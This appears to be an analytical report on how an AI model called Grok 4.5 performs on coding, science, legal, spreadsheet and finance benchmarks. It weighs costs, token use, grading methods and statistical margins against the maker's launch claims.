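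The index used DeepSWE 1.0 in each maker's harness, the combination that suits Grok 4.5 best. Replacing the model's 62 with 53 would lower its index score by three points. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis also made the grading of SWE-Atlas-QnA stricter in July and has since replaced or revised all three parts of the index. Grok 4.5's score of 76 therefore can't be compared with scores on the current version.

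Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 achieved its score at a cost of $2.49 per task (another passage of the same report gives $2.59), compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5. The cost was low because the model has low prices and used few tokens. SpaceXAI claimed that Opus 4.8 needs 4.2 times as many tokens as Grok 4.5. That ratio matches the averages on SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.8 wrote 67,020 tokens per task and Grok 4.5 wrote 15,954.

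At list prices, that output costs about 10 cents for Grok 4.5 and $1.68 for Opus 4.8. But the claim covers only output tokens, on one test, against one rival at its highest setting. Total tokens, most of which are input, are a better guide to what an agent costs to run.

| Tokens and cost per task | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index, makers' harnesses | 1.9 million, $2.49 | – | 6.2 million, $5.07 | 7.2 million, $11.80 |
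| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminus 2 | 308,000, $0.28 | 1.01 million, $2.41 | 200,000, $0.74 | 254,000, $1.43 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent | 754,000, $0.54 | 1.61 million, $1.92 | 978,000, $1.36 | 723,000, $2.05 |

The first row comes from Artificial Analysis and the other two from Vals AI. Grok 4.5 used fewer tokens than Opus 4.8 in both of Vals AI's tests, by factors of 3.3 and 2.1. On its general Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis also found that Grok 4.5 wrote over 60% fewer output tokens than Opus 4.8, a factor of at least 2.5. The reduction is usually smaller than a factor of 4.2.

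Opus 4.8 was easy to beat on token use. In Datacurve's runs of DeepSWE 1.1, it wrote 135,000 tokens per task, while GPT-5.5 wrote 46,000 and solved more tasks. Whether Grok 4.5 uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 depends on the harness. It used less than a third as many as either when each model ran in its maker's software, but more than either on Terminal-Bench with the Terminus 2 harness. Some of Grok 4.5's apparent efficiency may therefore come from Grok Build, xAI's own harness.

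Grok 4.5's token savings may disappear outside programming. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reports that on a test of professional work, Grok 4.5 scored 31.5 points per million tokens and Opus 4.8 scored 30.2, a difference of 4%.

The price advantage holds up better, because Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models in every test in the table. The Decoder suggested that with prices this low, gaps in the scores may not matter much. On Terminal-Bench, dividing the cost per task by the success rate gives about 41 cents per solved task for Grok 4.5 and $1.78 for Fable 5. A company with good automated tests can let the cheaper model try again when it fails. But if a programmer has to read every attempt to see whether it works, their time soon costs more than the tokens saved.

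### Science and mathematics

SpaceXAI said it trained Grok 4.5 on science and mathematics, among other subjects, but its launch announcement includes no scores for either. Artificial Analysis has since tested the model on several scientific benchmarks.

| Test | What a task is | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | A multiple-choice question at graduate level in biology, chemistry or physics | 93.1% |
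| SciCode | Code for a problem from scientific research | 55.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | A hard question from a specialist, most often in mathematics | 42.7% |
| CritPt | An unpublished research problem in physics | 15.4% |

Grok 4.5's scores fall as the tasks move from exam questions to research. It scored 93.1% on GPQA Diamond, missing about 14 of the 198 four-choice questions. That is a strong result, but the test leaves little room to distinguish one good model from another. The current Intelligence Index does not include it among its nine tests.

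CritPt is much harder to pass by recall or guessing. More than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions wrote its 71 problems, which Epoch AI describes as modelled on entry-level research projects. Each answer may be a number, a formula or a short program, with no options to choose from. Grok 4.5 solved fewer than one in six. A physicist could use it to recall a standard result or check a textbook derivation, but it would probably fail at most problems like these.

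These percentages can't be compared directly with the coding scores, because 43% on one test may be a better result than 83% on another. Artificial Analysis' published results for the model don't include a test of mathematics alone. The closest is Humanity's Last Exam, which mixes mathematics with many other subjects. In its launch report, Artificial Analysis named coding and office-type work as the areas where Grok 4.5 stood out, and did not mention science.

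None of these tests requires the long, tool-using work for which SpaceXAI trained the model. Terminal-Bench 4.0 does, and some of its 66 tasks are scientific. Judging by their names, these include identifying a sugar molecule from mass-spectrometry data and laying out an optical circuit. Grok 4.5 scored 10.6%, equivalent to seven tasks. Artificial Analysis did not report the scientific tasks separately, and the model did poorly on the set as a whole, so the score isn't evidence of a particular weakness in science.

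There is now a more direct test, Terminal-Bench-Science. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, it requires an agent to carry out 70 research workflows, written by specialists, in a terminal. Artificial Analysis lists no score for Grok 4.5 on it. There is therefore much less evidence about how well the model works as a scientific agent than about how well it programs, and its CritPt results give no reason to assume that it is equally good at both.

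## How good is it at legal work?

In July 2026, Grok 4.5 was apparently among the best models on the main test of AI agents' legal work, but it passed only about one task in eight. At launch, SpaceXAI said the model ranked first on this test, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) from the legal AI company Harvey. It didn't give a score or say which version of the test was used or who ran it.

### A task from Harvey's benchmark

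*Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced the test on 6 May. The test then had 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, graded on more than 75,000 criteria, about 60 per task. Harvey's team split real client matters into jobs that a partner at a large firm would give to an associate, a more junior lawyer. The agent receives an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of documents, some irrelevant, and must produce a file that a senior lawyer could review. The benchmark has since grown to 1,749 tasks, according to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*.

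One task concerns the fictional sale of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The buyer's lawyers are worried about change-of-control clauses, which give the other party to a contract certain rights if the company gets a new owner, so a customer might be able to cancel. The partner asks the agent to find these clauses, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The folder contains eight important contracts and other papers, including an annual report and a deferred compensation plan.

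Harvey's team planted nine legal issues in the documents and wrote 57 criteria, four to nine per issue. For example, the memo has to report that the Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. The criteria for an issue also cover its severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. Other criteria require the agent to total the financial exposure across the contracts, put all the necessary consents on one timeline, and reconcile agreements that define a change of control differently.

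The agent passes only if the memo meets all 57 criteria. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report with eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because the missing risk could change the price or come to light after the sale. That is a good reason to be strict about missed risks, but the criteria also cover formatting choices, and a memo with one wrong severity rating can still be a useful draft. Harvey's two posts about the benchmark give no score for human associates, so it is hard to judge how low a 13% pass rate is.

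### The claim to first place

Harvey launched the benchmark without a leaderboard and published its own first scores on 26 May. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported 7.1% for the leader, Claude Opus 4.7, and 2.1% for GPT-5.5. On 9 June, Harvey reported a score of 13.3% for Claude Fable 5 in a post preserved on Backlist's *@harvey* page.

Harvey had also announced a partnership with Artificial Analysis to run the test and publish a regularly updated leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) appeared on 7 July, one day before Grok 4.5, and covered 120 private tasks. Fable 5 led with 14.2%, followed by Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 with 7.5% each. Of the 28 models, 13 passed no tasks. Vals AI ran a separate version, also on 120 private tasks.

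Grok 4.5's reported July scores are about 13.3% on Artificial Analysis' version of the test and 12.92% on Vals AI's. Neither score is confirmed, because Artificial Analysis' launch article predates the model, and Vals AI's current leaderboard covers a later version of the test and doesn't include Grok 4.5.

| | Harvey's own runs | Artificial Analysis, July | Vals AI, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Harvey's | Its own, called Stirrup | Harvey's, slightly adapted |
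| Judges | Models from several families, averaged | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged |
| Fable 5 | 13.3% | 14.2% | 11.25% (unconfirmed) |
| Grok 4.5 | – | 13.3% (unconfirmed) | 12.92% (unconfirmed) |

If these figures are right, SpaceXAI was probably referring to Vals AI's version, because Grok 4.5 scored higher than Fable 5 on that version and lower on the other. The timing also fits, since Vals AI posted its evaluation on launch day. Kalak's 9 July news report, *Elon Musk*, attributed the ranking to the benchmark's developers, which would mean Harvey, but gave no score.

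Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 within two days of Grok 4.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). By 17 July, Meta's model had reportedly scored 20.0% on Vals AI's version, so Grok 4.5 can have held first place for nine days at most.

### Harnesses, judges and small gaps

Artificial Analysis changed more of Harvey's setup than Vals AI did. It replaced Harvey's tools for producing Word and PowerPoint files with a simple tool for running code. It also required the exact file name, while Harvey's grader accepts a close match. On the other hand, Stirrup condenses an agent's history when it outgrows the context window, whereas in Harvey's original harness and Vals AI's July version, the attempt failed.

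The judges can affect the result even more. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria a memo meets. If those errors are independent, a perfect Crestview memo would pass all 57 criteria only 56% of the time (0.99⁵⁷). Artificial Analysis said it had tested its single judge against a panel of leading models. Vals AI averaged the pass rates from its two judges, so its scores can include half-tasks. For example, a score of 12.92% is 15.5 tasks out of 120.

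Some of the private tasks were also faulty. According to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Harvey later removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Under the all-pass rule, an agent fails a task if it misses a single criterion, so up to 17 of the 120 tasks may have been impossible to pass in July.

In Artificial Analysis' version, Fable 5 passed 17 tasks and Grok 4.5 passed 16, which is a tie for all practical purposes. If eight of those tasks were the same, for example, there would be 17 tasks that only one model passed. Fable 5 would have passed nine of them and Grok 4.5 eight, the most even split possible.

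The two-task gap in Vals AI's version means little more. If one model passes eight tasks that the other fails, and the other passes six that the first fails, chance would produce a gap at least that large between equally good models 79% of the time. Muse Spark 1.1's lead of about eight tasks is more informative. If it passes 16 tasks that the other model fails, and fails eight that the other passes, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

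Results also vary between attempts by the same model. When Mercor gave GPT-5.6 Sol four attempts at each of 480 professional tasks, the model passed 99 of them on some attempts but not others. A second run of Harvey's 120 tasks could easily have reversed the order of Grok 4.5 and Fable 5.

### Most criteria met, few tasks passed

Leading models meet the great majority of Harvey's criteria. In July, Artificial Analysis reported criterion pass rates of 93.6% for Fable 5 and 91.1% for Opus 4.8. Assume a rate of 92% for Grok 4.5, between the two. If errors were independent, the formula for the steps of a long task would apply to criteria too. For a task like Crestview, it gives a pass rate of

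0.92⁵⁷ ≈ 0.9%

which is about one task in 120. The reported score of 13.3% is 16 tasks. The same calculation gives 2.3% for Fable 5, which actually passed 14.2%. The errors must therefore cluster in some of the tasks.

Part of the reason is that Harvey writes several criteria for each issue, so an agent that overlooks the Pinnacle clause will probably also fail the criteria on its severity, cost and remedy. If the model met every criterion on 92% of issues and none on the rest, it would pass 0.92⁹ = 47% of tasks with nine issues. The actual result is between 0.9% and 47%, so some errors seem to come in groups and others one at a time.

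Tasks also differ in difficulty. If the model meets 99% of the criteria in a quarter of the tasks and just under 90% in the rest, its average is still 92%. It would then pass 14% of tasks, almost all from the easier quarter. Shorter lists of criteria would also raise the pass rate, since a model that meets 92% of criteria passes a 25-criterion task 12% of the time. Harvey's published totals don't show how much each of these factors contributes.

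### What a lawyer would have to check

At these rates, a lawyer who gave Grok 4.5 fifteen jobs like Crestview would get about two drafts that met all 57 criteria. The other thirteen would each miss about five. The files wouldn't show which two were sound, so the lawyer would have to check all fifteen.

A spot check isn't enough to catch the errors in a draft. If a draft has five errors and the lawyer checks ten of the 57 points at random, the lawyer has a 37% chance of missing all of them. Because errors cluster, a lawyer who finds one should expect more in the same draft.

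A lawyer can catch a wrong figure in a memo fairly easily by comparing it with the contract. Finding a clause that the memo missed requires reading the contracts, which is much of the work the lawyer wanted to delegate. Grok 4.5 is therefore likely to save more time on drafting and collecting terms than on the final review, and it would be most useful to a lawyer who already knows the documents.

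Grupen and colleagues found that agents that checked and then revised their drafts had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, while those that skipped the review scored 1.2 points lower. These are large differences when the best score is 7.1%. They are only correlations, and better models may also check their work more, but asking the agent for a second pass takes little effort.

A draft that meets every criterion may still contain errors that the criteria don't cover. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal software and has a rival test, points out that an answer can cite a real authority that doesn't support the argument. Grok 4.5 may also invent facts, given its 54% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge.

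### Legal research and corporate law

In Harvey's tasks, the folder contains everything the agent needs, so an agent can do well by reading carefully and organising the material, even if it is not especially good at finding the law that applies. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests how well an agent finds the applicable law. Its 208 questions on American law require the agent to search cases, statutes and the web. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and the grading lists, which average about nine items, and an answer must satisfy every item on its list.

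In one sample question, a haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers. The compressors have failed, the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, and the company wants to know whether it can stop paying the leasing firm. The agent has to find Virginia's rules on finance leases, recognise that they apply, and explain why the company must keep paying.

| Model | Questions passed | Cost per question |
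|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 49.5% | $9.79 |
| Opus 4.8 | 43.8% | $2.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.4% | $7.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.0% | $1.09 |
| GLM 5.2 | 31.3% | $0.89 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.4% | $0.20 |

Grok 4.5 scored below Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but above GLM 5.2. The margin of error is about three points, so Grok 4.5 may be as good as GPT-5.5, but Fable 5's lead is too large to be due to chance. Grok 4.5 cost $2.87 per question passed, compared with $19.77 for Fable 5. Its results varied a lot between fields. It passed about 20 of 30 questions on health law, but only two of 22 on family law, where most models did badly.

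Grok 4.5 more than doubled the score of Grok 4.3, the previous model in the table, and Grok 4.6 later reached 48.1%. Grok 4.3's score contradicts Musk's claim, quoted by Kalak, that Grok had "always been very strong on law".

Corporate law was also Grok 4.5's weakest field on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of long professional tasks. The model passed 25.4% of the legal tasks, up from 16.5% for Grok 4, and its mean score with partial credit was 52.2%. If the tasks it passed earned full marks, the ones it failed averaged only about 36%, so many of those drafts must have been far from complete, unlike the near misses on Harvey's test. Mercor's figures therefore don't support its conclusion that the model gets close to finishing and then falls short.

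SpaceXAI chose the legal test on which Grok 4.5 looked best. The other two results suggest that it was better at working through documents it was given than at legal work in general, although the tests also use different harnesses and grading.

### Use by lawyers

Reports from practising lawyers are much harder to find than test scores. According to Kalak, the post that Musk shared contained testimonials from people who said they had used Grok to review legal documents, prepare court filings, do legal research and settle consumer disputes. It is unclear from Kalak's summary whether they used Grok 4.5 or whether a lawyer checked the results.

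Harvey, the legal-technology firm closest to the test, seems to have adopted models other than Grok 4.5. Harvey's *The Brief* (2026) announced on 17 July that customers could choose Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, Harvey (2026) added Claude Opus 5, which had scored 11.7% in Harvey's own run of the benchmark. The firm's list of announcements from June to August also includes Fable 5, but not Grok 4.5.

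Harvey therefore offered a model with a lower score than the one reported for Grok 4.5, though the two scores come from different runs. It may have had other reasons for its choice, such as contracts, data security or customer demand. Harvey did not announce that summer that it had added Grok 4.5 to its product, even though the model came first on its benchmark, but this isn't evidence that the model failed a trial.

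### The revised tests

Both evaluators have since replaced the versions they used in July. Vals AI adopted Harvey's corrected tasks, added a way to condense long histories, and now prompts agents to continue if they stop too early. As of 19 November, Grok 4.7 was in ninth place on this version with 18.33% (22 of 120 tasks), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.08%. Several of the changes make it easier to pass, so the difference between Grok 4.5's 12.92% and Grok 4.7's 18.33% does not measure progress between the two models.

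Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* made grading stricter by giving no credit to a draft that contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented or false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Three models, including Grok 4.7, judge the drafts, and Artificial Analysis found little sign that they favour their own work. Grok 4.7 scores 9.4% on this version, while the leader, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, scores 20.8%.

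Grok 4.7 scores higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in Vals AI's revised version, 18.33% to 16.25%, but ranks below it in Artificial Analysis' revised version, where GPT-6.2 Astra scores 15.0%. The most likely reason for the difference is the check for hallucinations. In Artificial Analysis' version, the two models met almost the same share of the criteria, but Grok 4.7 averaged 0.74 material hallucinations per task and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06.

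## How good is it at financial models, spreadsheets and other office work?

At launch, SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.5 for Excel, PowerPoint and Word files but published no scores for any of them. The company's Excel claims were about Grok Build, which writes a whole workbook on request. Independent testers have since measured this kind of work, most thoroughly in Excel. Grok 4.5 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 at building a financial model from scratch, but far worse at filling in a workbook with a fixed layout.

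### The add-ins for Excel, Word and PowerPoint

Users can open Grok in a panel beside a document through an add-in. SpaceXAI's *Grok for Excel* (2026) announced the Excel version on 20 July. A user can select some cells and ask what changed and why, and the add-in cites the cells behind its answer. It also writes formulas from a description, reruns a forecast under worse assumptions, and can draw on recent emails or on files in SharePoint and Google Drive. According to SpaceXAI's product page, *Grok in Excel*, it flags the cells it has changed.

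The Word add-in turns rough notes into a document with proper headings. Its edits appear as visible revisions, which the user can keep or undo one by one, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok in Word*. For PowerPoint, SpaceXAI advertises complete slide decks, speaker notes and summaries of reports.

The Excel add-in is free to install, but only subscribers on certain plans can use it, according to SpaceXAI's listing on Microsoft's marketplace. TechRadar's *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason* noted that those plans are all paid and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already offered Excel assistants.

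SpaceXAI says on its product page that "Data never leaves the workbook", but according to the marketplace listing, the add-in can send data over the internet. The listing is safer to rely on, because Grok 4.5 runs on servers, not on the user's computer, so the add-in has to send out any figures the model reads. A bank with confidential numbers would need to know where they go and how long SpaceXAI keeps them.

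Nobody seems to have published a careful hands-on review of the add-ins. TechRadar wrote that the model "is said to be an Excel genius", but relied on SpaceXAI's description and reported no trial of its own. SpaceXAI's announcement, product page and listing don't name the model that the Excel add-in uses, so test results for Grok 4.5 are only indirect evidence of how well the add-in works.

In September, Microsoft began letting some testers choose Grok models in its own assistant, Copilot, in the same three programs. Windows Central's *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel* reported that an organisation's administrators must switch the models on, and that testers in the EU and the United Kingdom were excluded. The article doesn't say which version of Grok they got, and by then Grok 4.6 had replaced Grok 4.5 as the flagship.

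### A test of investment-banking workbooks

The most detailed evidence comes from Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026). In each task, an agent receives a business scenario and source files and must build a complete financial model of the kind junior analysts build. These models are workbooks that use a set of assumptions to calculate what a company or deal is worth, or how a business will perform. Vals AI expects each task to take an expert at least five hours, while Grok 4.5 took 18 minutes on average.

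In the sample task, the agent works for a private equity firm, which buys companies to resell them later. The firm has received a software company's customer records and wants to know how well the company keeps its customers. The agent has to build four linked sheets that show the revenue gained and lost in each period, with switches that remove a product or region from every calculation. It also has to add checks that the totals agree. The instructions require typed-in numbers to be blue, formulas black and links to other sheets green.

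Agents attempt each task in two ways. In template mode, they fill in the expert's workbook, which has had its values and formulas removed. The score is the share of graded cells whose values match the expert's. In scratch mode, they start with nothing, and a judge model, GPT-5.4 Mini, checks the result against a list of criteria for numbers, formulas and presentation. The overall score is roughly the average of the two. All results come from 51 private tasks, which reduces the risk of contamination.

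| Model | Overall | Template | Scratch | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 73.67% | 77.0% | 70.0% | $12.35 |
| Opus 4.8 | 69.37% | 71.1% | 67.4% | $12.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.12% | 64.7% | 68.8% | $0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 66.99% | 65.6% | 67.8% | $6.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.54% | 61.8% | 66.8% | $3.27 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.73% | 54.7% | 70.8% | $3.06 |
| GLM 5.2 | 61.53% | 55.8% | 66.7% | $4.47 |
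| Grok 4.5 | 52.91% | 38.3% | 67.3% | $1.55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18.39% | 6.8% | 29.4% | $0.63 |

Grok 4.5 nearly tripled Grok 4.3's overall score but was still 16 points behind Opus 4.8, far more than the margin of about three points that Vals AI gives for Grok 4.5. All of that gap comes from template mode. In scratch mode the two models were level, and Grok 4.5 cost about an eighth as much to run.

### Right formulas, wrong numbers

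In scratch mode, Grok 4.5 passed 85% of the formula checks and 75% of the presentation checks, but only 60% of the number checks. Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if a wrong number in one of those cells makes the result wrong.

A small discounted cash flow model shows how this happens. It values a company by adding up the cash the company will produce in future, counting later cash for less. Suppose a company had $200 million in revenue last year. Revenue will grow by 10% a year for three years, and 15% of it will be left as free cash flow, the money that remains after expenses and investment. The discount rate is 10%, so $1.10 in a year's time is worth $1 today.

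Free cash flow in the first year is 15% of $220 million, or $33 million, which is worth 33 / 1.1 = $30 million today. After the third year, cash flow grows by 2% a year indefinitely. The standard formula for the value of all that later cash, the terminal value, is

terminal value = 39.93 × 1.02 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 509.1

where 39.93 is the free cash flow in the third year. Discounted over three years, the terminal value is worth $382.5 million today.

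Now suppose the agent copies the growth rate from the pessimistic scenario and enters 5% instead of 10%. It makes no other mistake.

| Calculated cells ($ million) | Growth of 10% | Growth of 5%, entered by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, years 1 to 3 | 220.0, 242.0, 266.2 | 210.0, 220.5, 231.5 |
| Free cash flow, years 1 to 3 | 33.0, 36.3, 39.9 | 31.5, 33.1, 34.7 |
| Discounted cash flow, years 1 to 3 | 30.0, 30.0, 30.0 | 28.6, 27.3, 26.1 |
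| Terminal value | 509.1 | 442.8 |
| Discounted terminal value | 382.5 | 332.7 |
| Value of the company | 472.5 | 414.7 |

All twelve formulas are correct, so the agent would pass every formula check on these cells. It would still fail every number check, and its valuation would be $58 million too low. A reviewer would have to compare the growth rate with the source document to catch the mistake, because clicking through the formulas would reveal nothing wrong.

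The share of correct cells is a poor guide to the size of the error in the final answer. If the agent had entered 10% correctly but used 3% instead of 2% for growth after the third year, only the last three results would be wrong, but the valuation would be $531.4 million, about 12% too high. The first mistake produced four times as many wrong cells, yet the valuation was off by a similar amount, about 12% too low.

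Like Grok 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also had a gap between formulas and numbers. Opus 4.8 passed 87% of formula checks and 61% of number checks, and Fable 5 passed 88% and 63%. *FrontierFinance*, a study of AI agents that build financial models (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), also warned that an error in a single reference can spread through thousands of connected cells.

### The trouble with templates

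Grok 4.5 scored 29 points lower in template mode than in scratch mode, the widest gap of all 77 models on Vals AI's leaderboard. Some of the gap comes from the grading. Scratch scores include formula and presentation checks, which agents pass more easily, while template scores depend only on values. On values alone, Grok 4.5 still fell from 60% right in scratch mode to 38% in template mode. Opus 4.8 rose from 61% to 71%, probably because a template shows an agent which items to calculate.

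Vals AI says this is because template mode requires an exact match with the layout as well as correct finance. Suppose a template has last year's revenue in column C and the first forecast year in column D. An agent that starts its forecast in column C could calculate every number correctly but put them all in the wrong cells. It would get no credit in template mode, while the scratch judge could accept the same numbers in any column. An agent also loses marks for each graded cell it leaves blank.

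Vals AI doesn't break down Grok 4.5's wrong cells into misplaced, missing and miscalculated values. The model may have stopped before it had filled in or checked the whole workbook, since it used 1.55 million tokens per task, compared with 8.47 million for Opus 4.8. Grok 4.6 and 4.7 used 3.05 million and 5.37 million, and their template scores rose to 54.7% and 65.6%, though their scratch scores hardly changed.

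But other models did well with fewer tokens. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 74.8% in template mode using only 1.27 million tokens per task. So Grok 4.5 probably also had trouble following the template's layout. The harness may have affected the result too, since Vals AI used its own harness for every model, while SpaceXAI's Excel claims were about Grok Build.

The template score is more relevant to many customers than the scratch score. Banks often have standard workbooks, and an analyst who updates last quarter's model has to keep its structure because other sheets refer to it. SpaceXAI also advertises the Excel add-in for workbooks that users already have open. Building a quick first model of a new company is closer to scratch mode, where Grok 4.5 did well.

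Scratch mode does little to separate the stronger models, most of which score between 62% and 73%. It also relies on an AI judge, GPT-5.4 Mini. Krumdick and colleagues compared another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with finance professionals and found that it consistently gave higher marks to financial models built by AI agents, even with a detailed grading list. If GPT-5.4 Mini also grades too high, every model's scratch score is inflated. Template mode doesn't use a judge, because software compares the values.

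### Which models it builds well

Vals AI divides the tasks into seven categories and weights them equally.

| Type of workbook | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Leveraged buyout (buying a company largely with debt) | 49% | 54% |
| Discounted cash flow | 41% | 66% |
| Merger or acquisition | 65% | 80% |
| Operating model (forecasting revenue, costs and balance sheet) | 62% | 67% |
| Comparison with similar companies | 39% | 73% |
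| Summary of a seller's data | 65% | 86% |
| Other | 49% | 59% |

Nearly all the agents did best on summaries of a seller's data and worst on buyout and discounted cash flow models. These models are long chains of calculations, so an early mistake affects everything after it, while a mistake in a summary usually affects only one part of the workbook.

Grok 4.5's lowest score was on comparisons with similar companies, where it was 34 points behind Opus 4.8. In these tasks, the agent must adjust each company's accounts for leases, one-off items and different financial years to make the figures comparable. With 51 tasks in seven categories, each score depends on only about seven tasks, so small differences mean little. The gaps of 34 points here and 25 in discounted cash flow are less likely to be due to chance.

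### Price, checking and later versions

Grok 4.5 cost $1.55 per task, much less than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which came out at about the same time, cost $0.37 per task and scored 14 points higher overall. Luna was ahead in both modes, though only slightly in scratch mode.

All of these prices are tiny compared with the cost of five hours of an expert's time, so the cost of checking and repairing a workbook matters more. Vals AI itself describes high scores on the test as "substantial but incomplete work". Krumdick and colleagues had finance professionals grade ten large financial models by human experts and by two AI systems older than Grok 4.5, and judge whether each would be quicker to fix or to rebuild. They would have rebuilt one of the human models, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's.

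In the same study, human experts spent about 18 hours on each financial model and averaged only 77.2% under another professional's grading list, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 and 61.8% for Opus 4.6. Krumdick and colleagues used different tasks and grading from Vals AI, so we can't use these figures to tell how far Grok 4.5 is from an experienced analyst.

Grok 4.6 raised the overall Excel score to 62.73% and Grok 4.7 raised it to 66.99%, but the cost per task roughly doubled with each version. Grok 4.7 scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 and costs more than half as much. As of 20 October, Claude Fable 5.1 led the test with 76.67%. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the test with one that uses a newer judge.

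### Questions about company filings

Analysts also spend much of their time looking things up. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) tests this with 450 private questions about listed companies. An agent can search American companies' official filings, read web pages, look up share prices and use a calculator. The questions include simple look-ups, comparisons between companies, past takeovers and short valuations.

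One sample question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer. American health insurers owe rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of their premium income on medical costs, depending on the plan. The agent has to find the figures in two annual reports, calculate the share for each year, and compare them with the minimum. The shares were 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, so on its overall figures Centene owed no rebate in either year but came closer in 2020.

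Three AI judges grade each answer. Vals AI marks certain facts as essential, and an answer that gets any of them wrong scores zero, while other answers can earn partial credit. This rule suits finance better than a simple average, because a well-written answer with the wrong key figure is of little use.

| Model | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 57.21% | $0.72 |
| Fable 5 | 56.31% | $8.06 |
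| Opus 4.8 | 53.92% | $4.22 |
| Grok 4.6 | 53.68% | $1.66 |
| Grok 4.7 | 52.25% | $2.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.76% | $4.15 |
| GLM 5.2 | 49.70% | $0.71 |
| Grok 4.5 | 48.35% | $1.16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.73% | $0.85 |

Grok 4.5 came within six points of Opus 4.8 at little more than a quarter of the cost. It was also faster, taking just under five minutes per question compared with nine for Opus 4.8. But Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, released the same week, was cheaper than Grok 4.5 and scored nearly nine points higher. GLM 5.2 was also cheaper and scored slightly higher. Its lead is probably real, because Vals AI ran each model three times and gives a margin of half a point for Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5's low cost, which made it attractive for coding, was less unusual for this kind of work.

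All models do much worse on valuations than on look-ups. The best score by any model in the financial modelling category is 34.5%, while the leaders in the main look-up and summary categories score above 80%.

Mercor's APEX-Agents test, which also covers corporate law, gave similar results on longer assignments. Grok 4.5 passed 37.3% of the investment banking tasks, fifth among the models tested, compared with 53.8% for Fable 5 and 50.6% for Opus 4.8. A year earlier, Grok 4 had passed 17.0%. With partial credit, Grok 4.5 averaged 44.2% in banking. If the tasks it passed earned full marks, the ones it failed averaged only about 11%, so few of them were close to complete. The equivalent averages were 27% in management consulting and 36% in law.

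Artificial Analysis has also tested the model's quantitative analysis of spreadsheets and documents. On that test, AA-AnalystAgent, Grok 4.5 scores 35.0%.

### Customer service at a bank

At launch, Grok 4.5 had the top score on τ³-Banking, with 33% against 31% for GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis. In this test, the agent acts as a bank's customer-service representative and uses software tools to handle requests, so it has little to do with investment banking. For example, a customer might report a stolen card and dispute a fee, and the agent would have to find the bank's rules and make the right changes to the account.

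The agent's score of 33% was the best available in July, but only two points ahead of GPT-5.5. It failed two requests in three, so a bank could hardly let it handle customers' accounts unsupervised.

Artificial Analysis now lists 42.1% for the same model. The test or its setup has probably changed since July, so the original 33% can't be compared with newer models' scores.

### The rating for general office work

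GDPval is a set of office tasks that OpenAI created with professionals from various fields. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval*, the set contains 1,320 tasks from nine industries, and the professionals had an average of 14 years' experience. The model has to produce files that someone could use at work, such as documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets.

GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis' version of the test. It produces an Elo rating, a measure that chess players use to compare their strength. A model's rating rises when a judge prefers its work to another model's, and rises more if the other model has a high rating. On the usual scale, the chance that a judge prefers model A to model B is

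*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. Grok 4.5's launch rating was 1543, in fourth place, between Opus 4.8 at 1600 and GLM 5.2 at 1513. If the usual scale applies, a judge would prefer Opus 4.8's work to Grok 4.5's about 58% of the time, and Grok 4.5's to GLM 5.2's about 54% of the time. The model was therefore competitive with both.

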